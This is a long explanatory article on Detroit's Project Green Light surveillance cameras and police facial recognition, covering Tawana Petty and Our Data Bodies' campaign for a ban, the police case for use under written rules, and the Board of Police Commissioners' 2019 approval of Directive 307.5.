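# Tawana Petty, Our Data Bodies and the dispute over Detroit's Project Green Light

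## How Project Green Light and police facial recognition worked

Project Green Light is a Detroit police program that began in January 2016. Shops, clinics, churches and other sites pay for cameras that stream live video to the police. In July 2017 the city added facial recognition, software that compares an unknown face with stored photographs and returns possible matches. Tawana Petty, a Detroit organizer, campaigned against both. Michigan Public (2019) reported that she asked why Detroit, a mostly Black city, would continue with a technology known to make more mistakes on people of color. Police Chief James Craig and Mayor Mike Duggan answered that the software only produced leads, which detectives had to check.

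Petty directed data justice work at the Detroit Community Technology Project (DCTP), a member of the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition. DCTP co-led Our Data Bodies, a research and organizing project that asked more than 130 residents of Detroit, Charlotte and Los Angeles how the collection of their data affected their lives. Petty also contributed research to *A Critical Summary of Detroit's Project Green Light and its Greater Context* (2019), DCTP's account of the program by Urban, Yesh-Brochstein and colleagues. Critics of the program wrote it, but their description of the program's design relies mostly on police briefings and the city's web pages.

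### The cameras

The police traced the idea to a finding, described by a police captain, that a quarter of Detroit's violent crime was happening within 500 feet of a gas station. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the city lies that close to a gas station. The department then modeled the risk and concluded that it was highest for late-night businesses such as gas stations and liquor stores. On January 1, 2016, eight gas stations began sending live video to police headquarters.

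A business that wants to join applies online, signs an agreement with the city and buys or leases its own equipment. It cannot use its existing cameras because the program requires separate high-definition ones. The City of Detroit's *Project Green Light FAQ* puts the cost of buying cameras at $4,000 to $6,000. Leasing costs $130 to $180 a month, plus $450 to $1,000 for installation. The FAQ lists the flashing green light at $400 to $500 and the compulsory signs at $400 to $650. The business also needs a fast internet connection, but it pays nothing to the city. In 2016, a deal with the cable company Comcast cut the upfront price from about $6,000 to $1,000, with monthly fees starting at $139.75 on a three-year agreement, according to BLAC's *Detroit's Project Green Light Announces Expansion*.

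The police and the city decide where the cameras go. Outdoor cameras cover all areas open to the public on and around the property and must capture license plates. Indoors, at least one camera must face the entrances people regularly use.

The video goes to the Real Time Crime Center, the police facility where staff watch the feeds and analysts run facial recognition searches. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Detroit Real-Time Crime Center* describes a 9,000-square-foot operation with a video wall 32 feet wide and, in 2017, a staff of 60, a third of them sworn officers. By March 2019 the center had access to more than 6,000 feeds, some from Green Light and others from private companies and from hidden cameras that the city had set up to catch illegal dumping.

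Sixty people working in shifts cannot watch 6,000 feeds, and the agreement with participants does not oblige the police to monitor the cameras at all times. Urban and colleagues report that staff "virtually patrolled" each Green Light site once a day, while officers visited about 184 sites a day in person. Participants could count on a faster response, but someone at the business still had to call 911. When the hundredth site opened, Craig announced that dispatchers would treat every 911 call from a participating business as Priority One, even for shoplifting or minor property damage, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Project Green Light celebrates opening of 100th location*.

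The program grew quickly once the price fell. It had 42 sites after eight months. New sites had been joining at about five a month, and the average rose to fifteen in the four months after the Comcast deal. In January 2018 Duggan announced a plan to make membership compulsory for late-night retailers, but the city later dropped the plan. By June 2019 there were more than 550 sites.

The types of sites had changed too. Gas stations, liquor stores and other late-night businesses still made up most of the list, but by April 2019 it also included 11 churches, eight schools, 12 pharmacies and at least 15 clinics, some of which offered addiction treatment or reproductive health care. More than 30 sites were places where people live or stay, such as apartment buildings, senior living centers and hotels. The software became so contentious in large part because identifying visitors to an abortion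 clinic raises different questions from identifying visitors to a gas station at 2 a.m.

### What the city bought

Detroit called for facial recognition proposals in November 2015, weeks before the first Green Light cameras went live at eight gas stations. The date comes from city contract papers that the Center on Privacy & Technology, a research group at Georgetown University's law school, obtained for *America Under Watch*, a May 2019 report by Clare Garvie and Laura Moy. The stated purpose of the resulting contract was to buy facial recognition "for the Detroit Police Department Green Light Locations."

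DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company that already ran Michigan's statewide police photo system, won the bid. The city council approved the three-year, $1,045,843.20 contract on July 25, 2017. *City Resolution 2017-18* (2017), from the Detroit Financial Review Commission, a state body that then oversaw the city's finances, gives a slightly higher sum of $1,048,444.40. A short comment in the commission's papers on the software's purpose covers image searches and information from phones, but not live video.

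The contract covered facial recognition searches of single still images after an event, and a mobile application that let any number of officers run searches from their phones. It also covered FACE Watch Plus, which scans live video, with capacity for at least 100 feeds at once.

DataWorks Plus was to set up the system to search Detroit's own 500,000 mug shots. Analysts in the police Crime Intelligence Unit, which includes the Real Time Crime Center, could also search SNAP, Michigan's Statewide Network of Agency Photos. SNAP holds mug shots, sex offender registry photographs, and pictures from driver's licenses and state ID cards. DataWorks Plus's *Facial Recognition & Real Time Video Feed Facial Recognition* (2017), the company's bid, put the state's collection at roughly 8 million criminal images and 32 million from licenses and IDs. Michigan has about ten million people, so many of them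 must appear several times. A search of SNAP compares a suspect with almost every adult in the state, rather than only with people the police have arrested.

### From a video frame to a name

*The Deposition of Deputy Police Chief Franklin D. Hayes* (2023) gives the most detailed description of a still-image search. Hayes was testifying for the city in a lawsuit over a mistaken arrest. By then, the police had added checks missing from the program's first years, but the core process was the same.

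A detective sends a picture, which may be a frame from a Green Light camera, to the Crime Intelligence Unit through an online form. Detectives cannot run the software themselves. An analyst decides whether the case qualifies and whether the picture is good enough. Sunglasses, a mask, shadow or a bad angle can make it unusable. Hayes said that no written standard set how dark or how covered a face could be, so the analyst used judgment.

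The analyst then loads the picture, called the probe image. The DataWorks Plus bid included tools to crop it, correct its brightness and build a 3D model of the head that could be turned to face the viewer. The software converts the face into a set of measurements, called a template, and compares it with the templates of the stored photographs. DataWorks Plus proposed running two matching algorithms side by side, from the companies NEC and ROC, on the theory that two would find more matches than one would.

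The search returns a varying number of candidates, each with a similarity score. The analyst compares the faces by eye and may reject all of them. If one looks right, the analyst reports it to the detective as an investigative lead. A lead is a possible identification, which the detective must confirm by other means, and it does not by itself justify an arrest. Later rules required a second analyst and a supervisor to agree before the lead was reported. Hayes testified that this three-person check was not yet in place in March 2019.

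In July 2019 Craig, the police chief, described a real case to a group of reporters, and Metro Times, a Detroit weekly, reported the steps. Police had a blurry surveillance image of a man who had shot someone after an argument on the east side, and no other leads. They ran a screenshot through facial recognition software. The first three candidates were wrong, but the fourth gave them a name, which led to a Facebook page with photographs of a man in the same sweatshirt and of the same getaway car. Prosecutors then issued a warrant. Craig chose this example himself, so it was presumably one of the better ones, but police still needed the sweatshirt and the car to tell that the fourth candidate was any better than the first three.

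### Scanning a live feed

Live-feed facial recognition uses the same kind of matching, but police don't first pick out a suspect, and there need not have been a crime. The software finds every face that passes in front of the camera and searches for it in a mug shot database or a watchlist, which is a file of people the police want to find. If the similarity score passes a set threshold, the software sends an alert to police workstations and phones.

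It is doubtful that this would have worked on Green Light cameras in 2017. ID Networks, a company that bid against DataWorks Plus, tried its software on video from a Green Light site that the police had recommended as well placed for capturing faces. It sampled footage from different times across 12 hours and got no usable facial template. The camera was angled down too steeply, headlights and reflections washed out faces, and video compression blurred the remaining detail. ID Networks was trying to sell a slower, more gradual project, and it tested only one site. But its explanation is plausible: installers had set up the cameras for general surveillance, and recognizing faces in moving video needs a different angle, better light and sharper pictures.

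### What Georgetown found, and what the city denied

Most people in Detroit learned about the live-video software from *America Under Watch*. The police had told the press in October 2017 that they were adding facial recognition to Green Light, as Biometric Update reported in *Detroit police adding facial recognition to video crime monitoring program*. But Garvie and Moy found no mention of it on the Green Light website, in the application form or in the agreement that participants signed, so a clinic could join without knowing that its cameras might one day be used to identify its patients.

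Garvie and Moy also obtained the Crime Intelligence Unit's written procedure for facial recognition, in effect from July 1, 2018. It barred searches of people based solely on their religion, politics, race or similar grounds. It also allowed police to "connect the face recognition system to any interface that performs live video," such as drones and officers' body cameras. They saw a conflict between the two provisions, since a camera at a church or an addiction clinic reveals the kind of information the first was meant to protect.

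It is not certain how long the police had been working under that procedure. The copy that Garvie and Moy cite has a revision date of April 1, 2019, and Hayes, when lawyers pressed him, knew of no earlier version of the facial recognition section. The searches began before then. A police department timeline dates the first use of the state's system to 2016, and according to a Michigan State Police email read out at the deposition, Detroit police used the state's search tool 4,078 times between September 2014 and July 2019, including some repeat searches for the same person.

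Craig replied to a draft of the Georgetown report on May 14, 2019, in a letter that Deadline Detroit printed in full. He wrote that the Real Time Crime Center and real-time facial recognition had nothing in common but the words "Real Time." According to Craig, staff watched live video with their own eyes, and a still image of a person went to the software only when there was reasonable suspicion that the person had committed a crime. He called the suggestion that his officers spied on HIV patients and women seeking abortions "slanderous accusations of epic proportions." City officials dismissed the report as "completely false and misleading," according to Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network*.

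Garvie and Moy's account was not completely false, since they had quoted the contract and the procedure accurately. But Craig was addressing what police actually did, and nobody has produced evidence against him on that point. Garvie and Moy wrote that Green Light cameras "may" be connected to the live system, and acknowledged in a note that it was unclear whether or when that part had begun to operate. Four years later, Hayes agreed under oath that the city appeared to have bought live scanning, but testified that police used only still images. He did not know whether the department still had the technical ability to scan live video. He also did not describe any use of the mobile search, and by then only the Crime Intelligence Unit could run searches through DataWorks Plus.

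The city had paid for live scanning, and its police had written a policy that allowed them to use it. But Chief Craig told reporters that July, "We do not want to do real time, and don't plan to." Garvie asked, in comments to Metro Times, why anyone would buy such a system without planning to use it, and pointed out that the police could change a policy whenever they liked.

Detroit's city charter requires police policies to be approved by the Board of Police Commissioners (the Board), a civilian body that oversees the department and handles complaints against it. Voters elect seven of the Board's eleven members, one from each city council district, and the mayor appoints the other four with the council's consent. The police never brought the 2018 procedure to the Board for a vote, and the Board did not approve a facial recognition policy, Directive 307.5, until September 2019. Craig said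 that in hindsight he would have gone to the commissioners first. He had not expected people to react the way they did.

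## The case for a ban: Petty, Our Data Bodies and the Detroit Community Technology Project

Some of the people whose reaction surprised Craig had been talking to Detroiters about surveillance for years. Petty began working with Our Data Bodies in 2015. In *Racial Disparities in Facial Recognition Technology Use in Policing*, an interview for a national civil rights coalition, she told Wildgen that she first heard about Project Green Light during that research but "filed it away" because it involved only eight or nine gas stations. She said that was naïve in hindsight. By the summer of 2019, she and her allies wanted Detroit to stop using facial recognition altogether, including the still-image searches that Craig defended. They did not think written rules could make it acceptable.

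### Seen or watched

Our Data Bodies was a team of five: Petty in Detroit, Tamika Lewis in Charlotte, Mariella Saba in Los Angeles, and the researchers Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Virginia Eubanks. DCTP ran the Detroit part and was already working on a related problem, the records that the city publishes online. McInchak's *Guidelines for Equitable Open Data* describes how DCTP asked residents what good and harm those records could do. DCTP then recommended that the city not keep personal information from people who use its services.

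The team wanted to know how marginalized adults made sense of the collection, sharing and analysis of their personal information. They also asked whether people saw a connection between being in a database, or being absent from one, and their ability to meet basic needs, and what, if anything, people did to protect their privacy.

Petty, Saba and colleagues (2018), in *Reclaiming our data*, drew on nearly 135 in-depth interviews in the three cities' "most historically marginalized neighborhoods." People described having to hand over personal information to get basic necessities. They said this information, which was sometimes wrong or about problems they had since overcome, followed them far longer than it would have followed someone better off. The team linked this to lost public benefits, insecure housing, missed jobs and more contact with the police.

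Interviewees in all three cities said they wanted to be seen but not watched. They wanted others to see and hear them as whole human beings, and they also wanted privacy. One told the researchers, "your face is not even your own anymore." The distinction between being seen and being watched helps explain how the campaigners could ask the city for more attention, such as better schools or affordable water, while rejecting its cameras.

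The team went to neighborhoods where people were likely to have had bad experiences. That is a sensible way to learn how a record can do harm, but not how common the harm is or what Detroiters in general thought of the cameras. The total combines three cities, so it doesn't show how many interviewees lived in Detroit. The interviews also covered data collection of every kind, not Green Light in particular. Petty later wrote that Detroiters could not shake the feeling of being watched even before the program grew. If so, Green Light cannot have been the only cause of that feeling, though it may well have made it worse.

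The team also turned its material into a workbook for community groups, *Digital defense playbook* (Gangadharan, Petty and colleagues, 2018). Lewis started it by compiling tips from people in Charlotte, according to Allied Media Projects, a Detroit media organization, and Saba brought in a method of community defense from Los Angeles. The activities were meant to help people talk about data collection without the fear and exhaustion it often brings up. One aim, Gangadharan and colleagues wrote, was to bring out "the differences between being safe and being secure." Petty later used the slogan "surveillance ain't safety" to make the same point.

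### The objections to Green Light

DCTP applied these ideas to Detroit's cameras in its June 2019 report. The report objected in part to the wording of two draft police policies, one on facial recognition and one on cameras mounted on traffic lights. Urban and colleagues pointed out that the police promised not to use the cameras for immigration enforcement, but did not rule out giving footage to the Department of Homeland Security. With approval from senior officials, police could use facial recognition to monitor protests. They could also use it for "other types of inquiries" besides criminal investigations. A private company could submit a picture for a search after filing an incident report. The person running the facial recognition program would also be the only one handling complaints that it was biased.

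Better drafting could fix most of these problems, and by late July the police had removed the provision on protests. But the rest of the report was about the cameras themselves, so redrafting could not resolve its criticisms.

One complaint was that businesses were paying for police priority. Some owners had told reporters that they felt they were paying for policing. Officials had also threatened to take the green light away from businesses that did not keep up their property, which would then lose their priority on 911 calls. Petty was on the editorial staff of Riverwise, a free Detroit magazine. That August, its *special surveillance issue* (2019) argued that extra service for Green Light businesses came at the expense of everyone else. That follows if the number of officers stays the same, since an officer hurrying to a shoplifting call at a member gas station is not available for a call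 from a house down the street.

Critics also complained that the program was growing faster than the police could monitor it, a strain police officials had acknowledged. Duggan's capital plan called for $4 million to expand the Real Time Crime Center and build two smaller ones. He also proposed putting Green Light cameras at transit stops and on buses. The police were already monitoring 23 cameras at a vocational school, and students had protested. Urban and colleagues argued that cameras deter crime only while people believe someone is watching, so each new site could weaken the effect of the others.

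The Riverwise editors predicted that overstretched staff would come to rely on facial recognition, and perhaps eventually on live tracking. This prediction is the weakest part of the argument. The police did run short of people to watch the feeds, but nobody has shown that they turned to live scanning as a result.

Urban and colleagues ended with a choice for Detroit. The city could buy more surveillance and build more jails, on the theory that people are the problem and punishment will control them, or it could reduce crime by improving living conditions through spending on things like housing, education and affordable water.

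The choice was less stark than they made it sound. Businesses paid for most of the cameras, and the city could not have spent that money on housing. The $1 million for the facial recognition contract would not have paid for much either. But the crime centers used public money, and the city could have spent the $4 million for expanding them on something else. The Riverwise editors suggested redirecting the private money too, by having each late-night business give $5,000 to health clinics instead of spending it on cameras.

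### Petty before the Board

Petty spoke at the Board's public hearing in a church on June 13, 2019. According to the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' *Draft Minutes* (2019), she represented DCTP and the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, and gave the commissioners a copy of the DCTP report because speakers had only two minutes each. She complained that the city had signed the contract long before it posted a policy, which it hoped residents would somehow notice. She said the turnout was large because organizers had spread the word. She also said that her mother was a retired police sergeant and her sister a captain, and warned that the software would put Black officers at risk as well as civilians.

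She returned two weeks later. Craig had withdrawn the facial recognition policy for revision, so the Board voted only on the traffic-light cameras, before hearing from the public. The Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' *Draft Minutes* (2019) for June 27, which spell her name "Tawanna," record her comments at length. She told the commissioners that they had just approved cameras that could work with facial recognition without letting residents speak, and called this a violation of civil and human rights. She asked them to reconsider.

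Then she made the argument that became central to the campaign: "This will be the largest experiment on black people in the United States." She said it would affect more than 700,000 Black people, which was too high. In her column a year later, she wrote that the number was more than 500,000. She called it an experiment because police were using software known to misidentify darker faces on a mostly Black city, and had done so for two years without telling residents.

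The Riverwise editors compared this to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated in order to observe the disease. The comparison is limited because Detroit's police were not studying anyone, but in both cases nobody asked the people involved for their consent. The editors also cited the lantern laws, which once required Black people to carry a light after dark so that white people could see them, also in the name of safety.

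Petty closed by asking the Board not to mistake her position for hostility to the police. She said she was pleading with them "as someone who loves and respects many officers on the force."

### Why not written rules?

The police sent the Board a new draft on July 25. A week later, twelve organizations urged the commissioners to reject it, in a letter that appears as the ACLU of Michigan's *Detroit Police Department’s Proposed Policy Governing Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). Petty signed for DCTP. The other signers included the Detroit Justice Center, the Arab American Civil Rights League and the racial justice group Color of Change.

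The groups argued that facial recognition was prone to error. They cited an MIT study that found face-analysis software less accurate on women and people with darker skin, and a test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mug shots. People of color made up 39 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress. Neither example involved the software Detroit had bought. The groups also said that federal immigration agencies had searched state license photographs, and warned that immigrants would trust the police less if Detroit used similar tools.

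The groups also objected on privacy grounds, even if the software made no mistakes. They argued that the Green Light cameras, the live-scanning software and the state's photo database would together let police follow people around the city. The letter cited *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that police need a warrant to reconstruct someone's movements from cell phone records. The groups thought widespread facial recognition on Green Light cameras raised the same constitutional problem.

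That is a good argument against live scanning, but a much weaker one against running one picture of a robbery suspect through a database. The groups opposed both, writing that approving any use "sows the seeds of the surveillance state of tomorrow." They acknowledged that the new draft would leave many of the purchased features unused, but did not see why the police should have bought features they were content to do without. They also pointed out that the police had used facial recognition for more than a year without oversight, and that the first draft would have let them use it at protests.

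The police removed the protest provision after people objected, which suggests that public pressure can improve a policy. But it mattered more to the campaigners that the police had included it in the first place. If the Board approved the system, a later chief could ask to restore the provision, and the cameras and software would already be in place.

Eric Williams, a lawyer at the Detroit Justice Center, told the Board on June 13 that the draft rules set a lower standard than the one for stopping a person on the street. An officer making a stop needs reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a crime. Under the draft, police needed only reasonable suspicion that a search would produce information relevant to an investigation, so they could target a suspect's cousin who had done nothing wrong. A tighter rule could fix this by holding police to the standard Craig said they already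 followed.

In an interview for the Riverwise issue, Williams raised a concern that no rule would remove. People had put up with cameras, he argued, because nobody had time to look through all the footage. Software takes away that protection because it can examine everyone all the time. The magazine's editors likewise wrote that even with better algorithms, "the technology would work against us." A more accurate system would wrongly identify fewer people, but it would also be better at tracking everyone else. The campaigners differed most on this point from people who worried mainly about false matches.

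### Green chairs and allied campaigns

The Riverwise editors admitted that many Detroiters were willing to accept the risks to feel safer, and said that opponents had to take their fears seriously. The editors proposed that neighbors look out for each other instead. In the issue's best-known example, Myrtle Thompson-Curtis, who co-directed an urban farm on the east side, used the slogan "Green Chairs not Green Lights." On July 4, 2019, she gave green chairs to neighbors so that they could sit on their porches and keep an eye on the street.

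She traced the idea to Milwaukee around 1980, where young Black residents remembered feeling safe as children because older people watched them from their porches. In the early 2000s, students in St. Clair Shores, a Detroit suburb, gave chairs to residents who agreed to sit outside while the students walked to and from school. Some older white residents had been upset at seeing so many Black teenagers in the neighborhood, but the two groups got to know each other.

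Thompson-Curtis offered no crime figures, and porch chairs seem unlikely to help at a gas station at 2 a.m. But the chairs do illustrate the distinction Our Data Bodies had drawn, because a neighbor on a porch may know the child walking past, and the child can see the neighbor too.

Other groups ran campaigns of their own. On its *Data Justice* page, the Detroit Community Technology Project (DCTP) names the Detroit chapter of BYP100, an organization of young Black activists, and the Green Light Black Futures coalition as collaborators. In a petition to the state legislature, printed in *Riverwise*, the BYP100 chapter, DCTP and three other groups supported one bill to ban police use of facial recognition across Michigan and another to suspend it for five years.

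### From Detroit to a national ban

In 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the country, Petty argued for a ban to a national audience in a column for Wired. News had just broken that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false facial recognition match, and he became the first widely known victim the campaign could cite. Petty wrote that Williams might not have survived if he had resisted. She called on Congress to ban government use of the technology and on other cities to pass their own bans.

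Her demands for Detroit went further than the coalition's had in 2019. She wanted the council to let the contract lapse, abolish Project Green Light, and require public approval before police acquired new surveillance tools. She also objected to police using the cameras to ticket people who broke pandemic stay-at-home orders. She suggested better lighting as a cheaper way to make streets safer.

The council extended the contract that September. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, quote Petty objecting at the meeting that Detroit was using a biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying crime victims wanted police to have every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council treated a charge of racial injustice as just another preference to weigh against the wishes of victims.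 That is a fair description of Tate's answer, but the paper relies on a news report of the meeting, which may have left out other responses.

In 2021 the council passed an ordinance on surveillance purchases. Petty, who by then had described herself as "beyond exhausted," was unhappy with its exception for emergencies. Police could decide what counted as an emergency, and the council could approve the exception in a closed session. She expected police to get around the law through repeated extensions and called this "a predictable slippery slope."

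Meanwhile, organizers had tried to bypass both the council and the Board through the city charter, which an elected commission was revising. In early 2020 the organizers began drafting proposals called the Detroiters' Bill of Rights. The Detroit branch of Data for Black Lives, a national group for which Petty also worked, describes three or four meetings a week, often late into the evening. Its members worked with two council members and many allies, including DCTP and Our Data Bodies. The proposals would have restricted facial recognition, removed the mayor's appointees from the Board and barred former police officers from serving on it. They also included many measures unrelated to cameras, such as a ban on water shutoffs and a cap on water bills at 3 percent of household income.

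Many of the proposals made it into the revised charter in some form. Duggan said the charter would cost too much, and Detroit voters rejected it in August 2021. They had to accept or reject the whole document, so the result is weak evidence of their views on facial recognition.

Petty still wanted a ban when she spoke to Wildgen, but she no longer expected one in most predominantly Black cities, especially those struggling with crime. New Orleans had adopted restrictions and then reversed them. Detroit's campaigners had won some small policy changes, she said, but the city was "far more surveilled" than when she began.

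Petty said that if a ban was out of reach, she would accept a moratorium until racial disparities were gone. The Riverwise editors had written in 2019 that fixing the algorithms would not help, and Petty's condition requires more than better algorithms. It covers how police use the software as well as how companies design it. Even if a company made its product more accurate, the police would still have to show that they no longer discriminated in whom they searched for and arrested.

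## The case for police use under written rules

The residents who spoke up for facial recognition mainly feared other Detroiters with guns, while Petty and her allies mainly feared what the police could do to Detroiters. At the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners' hearing on June 13, 2019, an assistant police chief reported 96 homicides and 265 nonfatal shootings so far that year. Craig, Duggan and their supporters argued that the police needed the leads from facial recognition and that written rules could prevent the abuses critics feared.

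### Violence and civil rights

Thomas Wilson, a resident who had spoken at the hearing, came back on June 27 to read the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners a letter he had published in the Detroit Free Press. He said civil libertarians worried about people's rights. "My civil rights will be violated," he told the board, "when one of these idiots picks up a gun." He saw a tool for catching gunmen as a protection of his rights, because a gunman who killed him would end his life and liberty.

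Martin Jones belonged to Detroit 300, a volunteer group that persuades witnesses to talk to the police. He told the June 13 hearing that he was all for civil liberties, but that "the one thing that is missing" from the speeches against the software "is the victimology." The group's president, Eric Ford, said his father had murdered his mother when Ford was 17. A minister listed in the minutes as Pastor Mo said that mothers phoned him to ask what had happened to their children and who had done it. He did not expect bystanders to have filmed the crimes, because "no phone is being pulled out when bullets are flying."

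Some supporters made weaker arguments. Wilson said privacy no longer existed, since he could look up the address of almost anyone in the room. But that doesn't justify letting the police look up people's faces too. Brian Ferguson, who led a neighborhood association, asked why people would care about cameras if they were doing nothing wrong. But a person who has done nothing wrong can still look like a robber, which is what worried many of the critics.

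Not all victims' relatives wanted the software. Kenneth Holloway's only daughter was shot dead while backing out of a parking space. He praised the police for their work on her case, which they had done without facial recognition, and asked the Board to vote no, saying the software would not stop crime. Brenda Hill, who had started a group for mothers of murdered children, thanked Craig for helping them but said she did not want facial recognition "right now."

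Holloway and Pastor Mo were talking about different benefits. A still-image search begins after the crime, so it can help identify a killer, but it prevents violence only if it leads to the arrest of someone who would have attacked again or makes others expect to be caught. Cwiek (2019), in *Detroit police commissioners postpone vote on facial recognition technology policy*, reported that the city credited Project Green Light's cameras with reducing crime around participating sites, but the argument for the facial recognition software was mostly about solving crimes.

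### Leads, checks and limits

Craig's fullest defense of the software appears in Government Technology's *Detroit Police Offer Facial Recognition Policy Revisions*, a reprint of a Detroit News story from about August 1, 2019. He relied on the requirement that two FBI-trained analysts and a supervisor agree on a match. Craig accepted that some algorithms produced more false matches on darker skin, but he thought these three people would catch them.

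Craig also said that in about a year and a half, the police had run 500 photos through the software and sent results to detectives for only 30 percent of them. In the rest, he said, "the analysts couldn't agree on an ID, so that's where it stopped." The count apparently left out searches through the Michigan State Police, whose system he said his department had used for 18 years.

These figures suggest that analysts turned down a lot of candidates. They don't show that the roughly 150 leads were right, which is hard to judge by eye because the software picks out the people who look most like the suspect. Craig told reporters that the software had helped in the arrest of a man charged with killing three people at an LGBTQ party, but that he knew of no convictions so far, according to Bridge Michigan's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019). That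 September, after more than 600 uses, he still had no figure for arrests.

Duggan's position had changed since Project Green Light began. At a press conference in January 2016, he said, "We've got facial recognition coming next," and talked about checking the cameras for people with outstanding warrants. WXYZ's *New rules over facial recognition approved, but distrust and confusion remain* (2019) contrasted this with his later view that the police should use the software only for violent crimes and not on live feeds. On July 18, 2019, he published a statement headlined "I Oppose the Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Surveillance." Petty told the Board the same day that, given his statement, it had no reason to approve the technology, but Duggan still supported searches of still images.

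A ban on live scanning had some appeal even among critics. Scotty Bowman, who ran a group campaigning for civilian oversight of police, told the June 13 hearing that comparing a suspect's photo with mug shots would be much like running fingerprints, but he objected to tracking people by their faces. Another speaker, Vasil Jacobs, was willing to work with cameras but not with software that could identify everyone in a public place. For people with these views, much depended on whether a ban would hold once the police owned the live software.

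Craig gave tours of the Real Time Crime Center to reporters, ministers, residents and commissioners to win over doubters. Commissioner Willie Bell said he had been skeptical before his tour but now supported the software. Supporters were still a minority at the Board's meetings that summer, but this is weak evidence of what the city as a whole thought, because organizers had worked hard to bring opponents out.

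The police still make the same argument. The Detroit Police Department (2024) described the FBI training as practice in "morphological comparisons," which means comparing the shape and arrangement of facial features by eye. The state police also train analysts on SNAP every year. The Detroit Police Department (2025) later called the comparison a "human centric process" and told the Board that it had developed its current policy with the ACLU.

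That cooperation came out of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The Board approved the new version on May 30, 2024, and the city agreed to enforce it as part of the settlement, according to the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the police ran nine searches in 2025, down 91 percent from 2023. Supporters of written rules can fairly point to that drop, but it came years after the first rules.

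### From the first draft to the vote

Hicks and White (2019), two of the Board's staff, recorded in *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5* that the police sent the Board a first draft on January 18, 2019. Activists noticed it in April, when the Board sent an email mentioning drones, facial recognition and traffic lights, according to Riverwise's *Detroiters want to be seen, not heard* (2019).

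At that point the police wanted much more freedom to use the software than they later asked for. On April 3, Craig wrote to the city council that officers could use it when they had reasonable suspicion that a crime had occurred, and that this was "not limited to only violent crime." When WXYZ asked him about the letter in September, he said he did not remember it and had always wanted to limit searches to violent crime and home invasion.

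On June 13, Assistant Chief James White told the hearing that the software would support investigations and would never be the only reason for an arrest. Jacobs complained that the police talked about murderers and rapists, while the draft would cover anyone who knew something about a crime. Shayne Sisco, who sat on a precinct's community relations board, supported the proposal but wanted the assurances in writing.

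A week later, White told the Board that the police would accept 15 of the 17 changes its policy subcommittee had recommended. But on June 27, Craig withdrew the facial recognition draft for "technical refinements," which included removing live video. The Board approved the other draft, on traffic light cameras, by 7 votes to 3, with one abstention. The minutes list Commissioner Jim Holley as both a yes vote and the abstention.

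The next meeting, on July 11, took place at a former school that was also a Green Light site, as Nowak-Boyd (2019) noted while live-tweeting it. Commissioner Willie Burton, elected from District 5, was the Board's loudest opponent of the software, which he called "techno-racism." Police arrested him at the meeting after he interrupted to ask the new chair, Lisa Carter, how she would run it. He had also raised facial recognition.

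A week later, Carter said that Burton had disrupted a presentation to a community volunteer and that facial recognition came up only after the disruption had started, according to the July 18 minutes of the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners. Reginald Crawford, a retired officer and former commissioner, said that nobody had seen an arrest at a Board meeting since the Board was created in 1974. Even if Carter was right about the interruption, handcuffing an elected police commissioner was a terrible way to persuade people that civilian oversight worked.

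Carter then surprised people by announcing that she opposed facial recognition. She called it flawed and biased against people of color, and said she would vote against Craig's proposal, though changes to the policy might help change her mind. At the same meeting, Kay Hearn of DCTP asked whether the city could get a refund on the live-scanning software it said it wouldn't use.

The police submitted a revised draft on July 25, and Craig presented it on August 1. He had cut the policy from ten pages to two. It limited searches to still images in serious cases, and it no longer allowed live scanning during a credible terrorist threat, since federal agencies would lead those investigations anyway. Craig told the Board that protest had prompted the changes. The civil rights coalition sent its letter opposing the new draft the same day.

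In mid-August, the Detroit Board of Police Commissioners promised to repost the modified policy and to announce "well in advance" that it intended to vote. On September 3, Hicks and White, the Board's secretary and policy manager, recommended that the chief hold hearings on alleged violations with at least two Board representatives, and that judges review cases in which the police had used the software. The 23 recommendations they sent on September 5 included neither proposal.

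The final draft reached the Board on September 12, according to a list of documents from the City of Detroit. A week later the commissioners approved it, 8 to 3. They heard from the public only after the vote, as they had with the traffic-light cameras in June. Residents had been able to comment on the revised draft for weeks, but the last changes were only seven days old, and the Board could easily have heard a few minutes of comment before voting.

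"This is a great day," Craig said afterward, according to Courthouse News. Carter now defended the directive and said its prohibitions addressed many of the public's concerns, according to Security Today's *Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2019). The software was the same one she had called flawed in July, but the rules for how police could use it had changed.

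### What the Board approved

The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), the text of Directive 307.5, is much stricter than the January draft. The table compares the two, using Craig's account of the draft, the Board staff's recommendations and critics' objections to the draft's wording.

| Subject | First draft, January 2019 | Directive 307.5, September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | Allowed during a credible terrorist threat | Ban on using the software with live or recorded video; still images only |
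| Mobile use | No ban, judging by the staff's list of new rules | Ban |
| Protests | Allowed with approval from senior officials | Ban on searches based "solely" on someone's views or presence at a lawful event |
| Immigration | No ban on giving footage to Homeland Security | Ban on using the software to assess immigration status |
| Eligible crimes | Any active criminal investigation, and "other types of inquiries" | Homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault and first-degree home invasion |
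| Penalties | Loss of access, discipline or referral to prosecutors | Dismissal, and a review for possible crimes |
| Reporting | One official to run the program and answer complaints of bias | Weekly and annual reports to the Board |

The rules for checking matches also became more specific. The January draft had a role for a "certified examiner." The approved directive made the three-person check compulsory and required all three people to sign off in writing. The detective receives a warning in capital letters that the lead is not a positive identification.

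Some of the limits are narrower than they sound. Cwiek (2019), in *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy*, described a ban on scanning faces at protests. But the ban included the word "solely," which was not in the staff's proposed wording, so police could still search for someone who had assaulted another person at a march. That seems a reasonable exception, though it means people at a protest depend on the police being honest about why they want a name.

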